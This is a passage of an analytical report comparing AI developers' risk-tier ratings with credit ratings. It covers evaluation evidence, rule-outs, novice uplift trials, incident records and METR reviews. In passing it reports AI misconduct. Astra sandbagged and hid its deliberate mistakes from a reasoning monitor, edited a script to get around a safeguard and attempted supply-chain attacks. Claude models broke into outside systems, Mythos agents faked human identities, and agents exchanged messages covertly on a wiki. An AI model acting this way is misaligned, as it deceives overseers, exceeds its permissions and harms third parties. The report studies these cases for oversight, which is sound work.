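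Anthropic already keeps this kind of record for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of each goal that the company has completed or significantly changed. One entry covers a goal about finding ways around Anthropic's own safeguards. Anthropic set the goal in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, completed it on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October. A similar archive for thresholds could record the old wording, the date and reason for each change, and the models whose ratings it would affect.

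## What the designations so far show

In September 2023 Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2, the second of its safety levels, and OpenAI had no tiers yet. By November 2026 OpenAI was selling a model that it rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in both of the other areas it tracks. Developers haven't kept every model in the most favourable tier. But models became far more capable in those three years, so developers could have moved them into higher-risk tiers and still understated the danger.

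### Three years of ratings

The table lists the main designations from the companies' policies and system cards (the reports they publish with new models). (P) marks a tier the developer assigned as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out the capability or lacked firm evidence of it.

| Developer | Model | Date | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
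| OpenAI | GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI | o1 | Dec 2024 | Medium | Low | Low |
| OpenAI | o3 | Apr 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | High (P) | Below High | Below High |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Feb 2026 | High (P) | High (P) | Below High |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | High (P) | High | Below High |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | High (P) | Critical | Below High |
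| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | High | Critical | High |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | Sep 2023 | ASL-2 | No tier | ASL-2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Mar 2024 | ASL-2 | No tier | ASL-2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 (P) | No tier | Threshold not met |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | ASL-3 | No tier | Threshold not met |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Sep 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | No tier | Threshold not met |
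| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | CB-1, not CB-2 | No tier | Threshold not met |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Aug 2025 | Early warning (P) | Not reached | Not reached |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

OpenAI's Low and Medium ratings come from the scale it dropped in April 2025. At Anthropic, a model with CB-1 capabilities could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and one with CB-2 capabilities could replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new ones. Google DeepMind's "not reached" means that a model has not reached a critical capability level. The company also sets early-warning scores below those levels. When Deep Think reached the early-warning score for weapons, the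 company added safeguards while it investigated further.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 therefore has no cyber tier under the policy, although Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the model as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world.

Developers have often placed a model in a new tier as a precaution. When OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in biology, it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, according to the text preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 its ASL-3 protections on similar grounds. Both companies applied the strict rule for uncertain cases, under which a model moves up unless the developer can show that it's below the threshold. This is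 probably the best evidence in the table against inflation, but it is limited because outsiders can't see when a developer should have applied the rule and didn't.

A precautionary rating can also last a long time. More than a year after GPT-5, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes the High rating in biology as precautionary and notes that laboratory studies could change it. The card's summary lists Astra as High without this caveat. Someone who read only the summary would take the biology rating to be as firm as the cyber rating, which rests on working attacks.

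### Measuring compression

Entropy measures how evenly models are spread over the tiers of a scale. If a share *p* of the models is in a given tier, that tier contributes −*p* × log₂ *p*, and the entropy is the sum over all tiers. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. With four equally used tiers, the entropy is 2 bits, because it takes two of these questions to find out which tier a model is in. If 90% of models are in one tier and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.47 bits, because guessing the fuller tier would be right 90% of the time. If every model is in the same tier, the entropy is zero.

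OpenAI has rated six of the models in the table, from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, on its 2025 scale. The scale has three possible ratings, so their entropy can be at most 1.58 bits.

| Area | Below High | High | Critical | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 |
| AI self-improvement | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |

The cyber ratings are as spread out as they could be, while those in the other two areas are bunched together. But six models are far too few to show much. Removing o3 alone lowers the figure for biology from 0.65 to zero. OpenAI also builds each model on what it learned from the last, so six ratings contain much less information than six unrelated ones would. For example, once GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High in cybersecurity, its successor was very unlikely to be rated lower.

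The cyber ratings are spread out because models became more capable over 19 months, so the spread doesn't help a customer choose between OpenAI's newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol are both rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. A wide spread also doesn't rule out inflation. If OpenAI had made each move to a higher tier one release too late, the ratings would still be spread over three tiers. The bunching in biology may be correct, because the gap between High and Critical is large and five successive models could all fall within it.

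### Astra in August and September

OpenAI's rating of Astra is the most detailed public record of a developer giving its own model the worst tier on its scale.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity |
| 7 August | Announced this and paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
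| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations and published the system card |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra, also Critical |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, is weak evidence. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra the description of a flaw from 2023. The model failed to exploit it, but remembered a different flaw from 2024 and used that to take control. OpenAI acknowledges that such memories may have inflated the score, so its newer version of the test matters more.

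The expert-led assessments came closest to the wording of the Critical threshold. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard tools and up to 64 copies of the model to work as assistants. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra developed a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which it did in another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Of 22 further targets based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra broke into ten and GPT-5.6 Sol into one.

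OpenAI rated Astra above High, although it had grounds to keep the model there. The threshold requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems, and the two main demonstrations covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have argued that the evidence fell short of "many" and waited for more, but it interpreted its vague wording against its commercial interest.

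Astra's Critical rating is only weak evidence against inflation, because the case wasn't close and even a lenient developer might have chosen Critical to avoid looking absurd. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a developer is equally likely to be honest or lenient. With evidence this strong, an honest developer might choose Critical 95% of the time and a lenient one 75% of the time. Seeing the rating should then raise the chance that the developer is honest from 50% to only about 56%. If the evidence were evenly balanced, an honest developer might choose the higher tier 60% of the time and a lenient one 20%, and the same rating would raise the chance to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why outsiders would learn much more from a strict decision in a close case.

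The case also doesn't test the most important judgement for the release, whether Astra's safeguards were good enough. According to the card, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards before OpenAI's leadership decided. The public can read only a summary of the internal Safeguards Report, because the full version contains details that could help attackers. That's a legitimate reason to withhold them, but it means outsiders mostly can't check the safeguards, while they can partly check the tier. A developer could therefore be strict about the tier and still be generous in judging its safeguards.

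Some of the evidence on safeguards is public. Before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in tests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure covers only the model itself, not OpenAI's further layers of monitoring. It is a large improvement, but OpenAI hasn't said what refusal rate would have been too low for a Critical model.

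### GPT-6.2 Astra and the price of a second bad rating

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for self-improvement. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol falls short of that level, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, a blogger who is often scathing about system cards, credits OpenAI for admitting Astra's High rating "rather than dodging".

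OpenAI deserves the credit, but this admission probably required little extra of the company. A High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls, and OpenAI had already tightened its security for Astra because of the Critical cyber rating. Once a model is in the worst tier in one area, an unfavourable rating in another adds few requirements. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about biology. He doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra belongs at Critical there but isn't confident, and he would worry more if the model weren't already Critical in cybersecurity.

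The most informative designations are therefore the first ones in each tier, when a developer still has to build the safeguards. For OpenAI, those were High in biology in the summer of 2025, High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and Critical in cybersecurity in September. It made the first two as a precaution but waited for firmer evidence before making the third, though it had already tightened security in August, when it couldn't yet rule Critical out.

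The date of the self-improvement rating is harder to interpret. In September OpenAI rated the first Astra below High, and eleven weeks later it rated the next version High. One of the tests behind the September decision used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them. In the card, OpenAI describes this result as below the indicative threshold but doesn't state the threshold. It adds that the model still solved only some of the hard debugging tasks, and that a separate test of training small models doesn't demonstrate an ability to run training at the frontier. These arguments are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if the card gave the threshold.

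### How good are the rule-outs?

A developer can inflate its ratings by concluding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold when the evidence is unclear, so it will seldom need to lie about a model that obviously has. The quality of published rule-outs therefore matters more than the number of high-risk designations.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, reviewed the evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published. His main complaint was that the companies reported strong test results and then declared the model safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

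OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests for o3, which got almost everything right on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. Stein-Perlman pointed out that such results look like evidence of a dangerous capability, and OpenAI didn't explain why it had concluded otherwise. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind gave scores on six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic ruled out a need to give Claude Sonnet 4 the stronger biological safeguards it applied to Opus 4, but didn't make clear which tests it had based this on or what result would have led it to decide otherwise. Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were doing too little to bring out their models' full abilities.

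None of this shows that the ratings were wrong, since a company can have a good reason for a rating without publishing it. But a rating is inflated when it goes beyond the evidence, and readers can't check for that if they can't see how the evidence leads to the rating.

The companies generally answer that no single test decides a tier. OpenAI makes a holistic judgement and treats its scores as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also withholds some details of its biological scenarios because they might be hazardous, although it shows them to selected outsiders. Both points are fair, but neither explains why a company can't state, in general terms, which result would have moved the model to a higher tier.

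By September 2026 OpenAI's reporting on biology had improved. For every High-level test, the Astra card gives a score from human experts and the threshold based on it. It also gives two versions of each Astra score, because Astra refuses many biology questions. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly, below the 80% threshold, but scored 90% when refusals were counted as correct answers. OpenAI relied on the second, less favourable figure, which put Astra over the threshold on that test.

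OpenAI has weaker grounds for ruling out the Critical tier in biology. To test whether a model could help experts design new pathogens, it uses harmless stand-ins for the real task.

| What the model has to predict | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells for gene therapy package DNA | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| How mutations affect the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
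| Which mammals' cell receptors let bat coronaviruses enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra fell short of the thresholds on all four tests. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI set their thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, calling them preliminary and difficult to choose. A developer that picks new tests and thresholds for a model it's about to release has an obvious opportunity to choose ones the model will fall short of. OpenAI says it was already working on the replacements before it began testing Astra. It also published Astra's results on the two tests it was retiring, and Astra fell short on those too, scoring 0% against a threshold of 30% and 11% against a threshold of 90%.

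The score of 0% may reflect the form of the question more than Astra's grasp of biology. The model sees five proteins and has to work out which of them bind to a target. Exactly one does, but the model isn't told how many. Anyone who knew there was only one would score about 20% by guessing. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had learned the number of correct answers from the name of a setting in the test software. Scores can therefore differ between versions for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the models are.

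A low score from Astra is weaker evidence of low ability than the same score from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and this weakens every rule-out in the card. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to underperform in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." Astra hid its mistakes only when told to evade detection, and there's no sign that it underperformed on the biology tests.

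Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, object to the way companies phrase such findings. They add the words they think are missing from the frameworks in force in early 2025, so that the ASL-2 standard, for example, is described as appropriate for models that Anthropic believes are safe enough for it. The wording matters because test scores are only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. A tier assigned because a model failed tests should therefore come with an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and none of the five frameworks they reviewed asked for one.

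The piece is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster. Few developers would accept that premise, but the request for a probability doesn't depend on it. If OpenAI stated that Astra had, say, a 10% chance of actually being Critical in biology, outsiders could compare its confidence with later results.

### Anthropic's rule-outs on automated research

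Anthropic's judgements about automated research are the closest thing to a series of borderline cases. In 2026 the company repeatedly concluded that a model had not crossed its threshold, and it gave different reasons as the models improved.

In February, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 people surveyed believed that three months of improvements to the surrounding tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

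It makes sense to ask staff who use a model every day, because they notice failures that tests miss, such as the model losing track of a project after a few days. But a survey of 16 people is imprecise. If 17% of the staff who could have been asked believed the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. The respondents also work for the company whose product they're judging, and many employees own shares in it.

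In April Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. For the previous model, the numbers fell after Anthropic discussed the question with respondents. Anthropic suspected the same would happen again, but it didn't hold such discussions this time.

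It was right not to rely on them. Some respondents may well have misunderstood the question, and talking to them would correct that. But if a company goes back only to people who gave the unfavourable answer, it will correct mistakes in only one direction, because it won't contact anyone who misread the question and gave the favourable answer, no. The remedy is to question everyone again, or a random sample, and publish both sets of answers.

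Anthropic based the April decision partly on the survey, but its main argument was that it had used the model extensively and found it far from able to replace its researchers, particularly senior ones. Staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic argued that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, since research also needs computing power and good choices of what to try. The argument is plausible, because someone who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. But the rule-out then depends heavily on how productivity converts to progress, which nobody can measure well.

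By September, Anthropic was citing trends instead of the survey. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the model well below the company's human researchers and reports that its effect on the pace of research is in line with current trends. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development that could be attributed to AI. Outside testing was consistent with both conclusions.

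The threshold, however, covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, and the reason summarised in the Opus 5.5 card deals only with what the company had observed. Seven weeks later, in November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold based on expected progress. It may have learned a good deal in between, and the September finding concerned one model while the November one concerned the company's progress as a whole. Still, the September summary would have been easier to trust if it had included the forecast, because a company that expected to meet the threshold by the end of the year could truthfully report in September that it hadn't seen a doubling yet.

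Anthropic was more open about its doubts in the biological rule-outs from the same month. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 lacked CB-2 capabilities. A judgement that uncertain might not have met the stricter burden of proof in the company's policy before February. Anthropic then compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 and found that the newer model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the older one below CB-2. This is a reasonable shortcut, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 for the same reason, so the two rule-outs shouldn't count as separate evidence.

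### When a dangerous rating sells the product

An AI developer may benefit from an unfavourable tier, unlike a company whose bonds are rated junk, because the tier also indicates how powerful its product is. Customers who defend computer networks want the model that is best at breaking into them, and investors want to back the leading company.

The publicity for Astra shows how close a warning about a model can be to a claim to be ahead. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the 100% score on ExploitBench among the model's achievements, although the system card warns that the score may be inflated. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported the Critical rating alongside OpenAI's talk of a new era. Anthropic's message to investors in November was also both a warning and a claim to be ahead.

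This complicates the comparison with credit ratings, where a strict rating is good evidence that the rater resisted pressure. A strict AI tier could mean that the developer was honest, or that it liked the attention. Collman and his co-authors argue that competition pushes developers to play down their risks because an honest account would frighten investors and lawmakers, but so far investors don't seem easily frightened.

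Publicity is still unlikely to outweigh the cost of a new tier in most cases. A developer can get nearly all of the attention without the obligations by publishing the impressive scores and rating the model just below the threshold. Suppose a first Critical rating costs $300 million in delays and safeguards and brings in $50 million of extra business. The developer is $250 million better off with the lower tier. The balance can change with the next model, when the safeguards already exist. If a second Critical rating adds only $20 million in costs and is still worth $30 million in publicity, the developer gains by overstating. Developers therefore probably have an incentive to understate the first time a model crosses a threshold, and perhaps a mild incentive to overstate afterwards.

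An overstated tier would do less harm than an understated one, since it brings more protection than the model needs. But if developers announced dangerous capabilities that later proved ordinary, governments and customers might take the next announcement less seriously. Astra's rating doesn't look overstated, because the model did break into the browser and the operating system.

The value of publicity also varies by area. A company can sell skill at finding software flaws, and it can impress investors with a model that speeds up research. But it has no legitimate customers for help with biological weapons, and it can advertise drug discovery without mentioning them. So in biology, little offsets the savings from a favourable rating. Biology is also where OpenAI's latest tests for the worst tier rely on preliminary thresholds and stand-ins for the real task, and where Anthropic acknowledged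 uncertainty in its rule-out.

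## How tiers can be checked against outside evidence

Investors can eventually find out whether a rating agency was too generous by seeing which borrowers default. The catastrophes that AI risk tiers describe are too rare to provide a similar check, so outsiders have to rely on other evidence, such as shared tests, trials with volunteers, incident records and reviews of the developer's private files.

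### How defaults test a credit scale

S&P checks its ratings by grouping companies according to their grade at the start of a year and counting how many later default. Its annual default study goes back to 1981. The long-run averages are approximately these:

| Grade | Default within one year | Default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0% | 0.3% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.4% |
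| BBB | 0.15% | 1.4% |
| BB | 0.6% | 6% |
| B | 3% | 16% |
| CCC and below | 26% | 46% |

On a well-calibrated scale, worse grades have higher default rates, and a grade carries about the same risk in every industry and type of debt. S&P's corporate grades are in the right order except at the top, where defaults are too rare to separate AAA from AA. Default rates can still vary from year to year, so a fair test needs both good and bad years. For example, about 10% of speculative-grade companies defaulted in 2009 and under 2% in 2021. Comparing types of debt showed that A-rated structured securities defaulted about 15 times as often as A-rated companies.

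Agencies also publish transition tables, which show how companies in each grade were rated a year later. About 87% of the companies that S&P rates BBB still have that grade after a year, about 3% have risen to A and about 3% have fallen to BB. S&P has stopped rating most of the rest. If many of an agency's new ratings fall within a year or two, the agency probably set them too high.

The accuracy ratio measures how well an agency ranks companies by risk of default. To calculate it, an analyst pairs every company that defaulted with every company that didn't. The ratio is the share of pairs in which the defaulter had the worse grade, minus the share in which it had the better one. If those shares are 85% and 5%, and the other pairs are ties, the ratio is 80%. A perfect ranking scores 100% and random grades score about zero. S&P's ratio averages a little over 80% for defaults within one year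 and roughly 75% within five.

A high accuracy ratio doesn't rule out inflation, because an agency that moved every company up one grade would still rank them in almost the same order. The change would show up only in the default rates, with BBB companies now defaulting as often as BB companies used to.

This check needs a lot of data. Suppose 0.15% of BBB companies should default each year, but an agency's leniency has doubled the rate to 0.3%. An analyst would need about 6,000 company-years, such as four years of data on 1,500 companies, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Rating agencies can supply that much. S&P counted 145 corporate defaults in 2024, and US rules require recognised agencies to publish figures on defaults and rating changes in a common format.

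### Why nobody can count catastrophes

No frontier model is known to have caused harm on the scale that the thresholds describe. But the record is short. Suppose developers have released 30 comparable models without a catastrophe, and each model had the same independent chance *r* of causing one. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *r*)³⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is

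*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

So at 95% confidence, 30 models without a catastrophe still allow a rate of about 10% per model.

| Models released without a catastrophe | Highest rate per model still allowed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if each of 30 models had an alarming 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, it is more likely than not that none of them would cause one. Dividing the models by tier leaves even less evidence about each tier. If 20 models in a lower-risk tier and ten in a higher one had caused no catastrophes, the true rates could still be as high as 14% and 26% (at 95% confidence), so nobody could tell whether the higher tier was more dangerous.

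Safeguards make outcomes harder to interpret. OpenAI's tiers describe what a model can do without safeguards, so if a Critical model does no harm, the safeguards may have worked or the tier may have been too strict. Safeguards can also fail without causing a disaster, through luck, and a count of disasters would miss those failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it and retroactively worsened its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

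Developers also replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after the first Astra, whereas an investor can follow a bond for ten years. Preparing a biological attack could take longer than the time between a developer's releases.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treats Anthropic's original safety levels as a measure of a danger that nobody can observe directly. Such a measure is valid if it tracks the real danger, and reliable if different people get the same answer when they use it. Defaults test the validity of credit ratings, whereas most of the available checks on AI tiers test reliability, by showing whether someone else gets a similar result. Kasirzadeh adds that several models could be dangerous in combination even if each is below the threshold, which a check of one model at a time would miss.

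### The same test for every developer

The simplest substitute for default data is to give every developer's models the same test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On its hardest set of hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one task that AISI thought might take a human expert 12 hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

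The gap of 2.8 percentage points between GPT-5.5 and Mythos is too small to matter much, because two equally good models would often differ by more than that even with 100 independent tasks. But OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber tier for Mythos, so no one could have learned from the tiers alone how similar the models were.

Shared tests can also show whether a developer's tiers are in the right order. Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated Astra Critical and Sol High, which matches the order of their scores. But the scores can't show where the threshold between the two tiers should be, because OpenAI and Irregular haven't said what score would correspond to Critical. If they agreed on one,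 Irregular could check the tier as well as the order.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month for the risk that AI agents inside a company might start operating outside its control. Assessing all four at the same time avoids comparing one company's spring model with another's autumn model, which matters because models improve so fast.

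Common tests become less useful as models improve, as Anthropic's task-based tests for automated research have. Developers may also train models in ways that raise test scores without changing the models' behavior elsewhere. Cotra (2026) makes this complaint about alignment tests in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, since it is hard to tell whether a model scores well because it is safer or because it has learned to do well on the test.

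### What AISI found when it tested Astra

AISI placed Astra in a simulation with people who maintain open-source software. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on the maintainers. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into a program so that it reaches everyone who installs it.

The results of OpenAI's own simulation were more favourable to Astra. In 54,218 tasks based on the company's internal coding work, a monitor flagged 34 cases of more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's cases included changing a script to get around a safeguard and using a service's credentials to read Slack messages. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. Socket notes that these results support OpenAI's claim that Astra behaved better in the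 settings OpenAI tested, but do not show that Astra will stay within its instructions everywhere.

The two simulations are consistent, because a model can behave better on ordinary coding tasks and still attack people in a different setting. AISI's result mostly concerns how Astra uses its abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tier for that, so even a very bad result wouldn't have changed the model's rating. The result doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical rating either, which was already the worst available.

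### Trials with novices

OpenAI's High threshold in biology requires that a model meaningfully help novices. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning some novices to use AI and others to use only the internet, then comparing how often each group succeeds.

Between June and August 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest published laboratory trial of this kind. Its 153 participants attempted five harmless tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to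 2.6.

Only nine people completed the sequence, four with AI and five without. With so few completions, the results are consistent with AI having cut the success rate by more than three-quarters or nearly tripled it. The researchers would have needed more than 600 participants to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

AI helped more in studies that didn't involve laboratory work. In a trial by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. In Anthropic's own trial for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who didn't. Good answers and plans evidently don't guarantee success in the laboratory, where novices also need practical skill.

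These results suggest that the precautionary ratings of 2025 weren't too favourable and may have been stricter than necessary. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections in May and OpenAI rated GPT-5 High in August, but the laboratory trial found no large benefit from models of that period. However, the trial compared AI with the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, so a model could meet the threshold without showing much benefit in the trial.

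Active Site published its results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. By then the leading developers had newer models, which may help more. The participants also had only weeks to learn, and a determined group could take much longer. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Without the design and numbers of those trials, outsiders can't use them to check the company's rule-outs.

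### What incident records can and can't show

AI agents have already broken into real computer systems, so incidents could provide a check on cybersecurity tiers that is closer to the one defaults provide on credit ratings. One break-in can prove that a model has an ability its developer had ruled out. A long period without incidents proves much less, because the model may have had no opportunity to break in or nobody may have noticed when it did.

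Anthropic's searches show how easily a company can miss an incident. On 30 July 2026, it reported that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems in three cases during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a test partner's mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them.

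That incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic had released the model in February without knowing about it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious. However, Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models and may have shared some of their blind spots.

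Testers can cause incidents too. On 4 August AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Agents in that test also created fake human identities to deceive people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, unlike in Anthropic's cases.

Outsiders usually learn about an incident only if someone chooses to disclose it. Moody (2026) reports in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages, and that the company apparently knew for months before the public did. Bond investors can check a credit rating against missed payments, which they learn about without depending on the rating agency. For AI incidents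 to provide a similar check on risk tiers, developers would have to report them by a fixed deadline, along with how often the model had a similar opportunity and did nothing wrong.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has compared Anthropic's conclusions with the company's private evidence several times. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, although some parts needed more analysis.

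METR (2026) was harsher in its next review. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey of its staff to conclude that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because it was small, its questions were too coarse and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

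METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own later tests had shown that the model lacked important research abilities, and nobody had reported the model automating a whole field. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's report. A rating can therefore be correct even when the evidence its developer presents isn't enough to support it. Counting defaults would never reveal this problem, since the outcome was fine.

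In October METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had raised its assessment of this risk from "very low" to "low". It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent much of the harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic's assessment was right. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

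They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. The agreement therefore applies only to the models of July 2026. If a more capable model had the same safeguards, the main reason for thinking the risk was low would no longer apply.

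Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the wider access that METR has since received. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But the review finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although Anthropic had judged that they had not.

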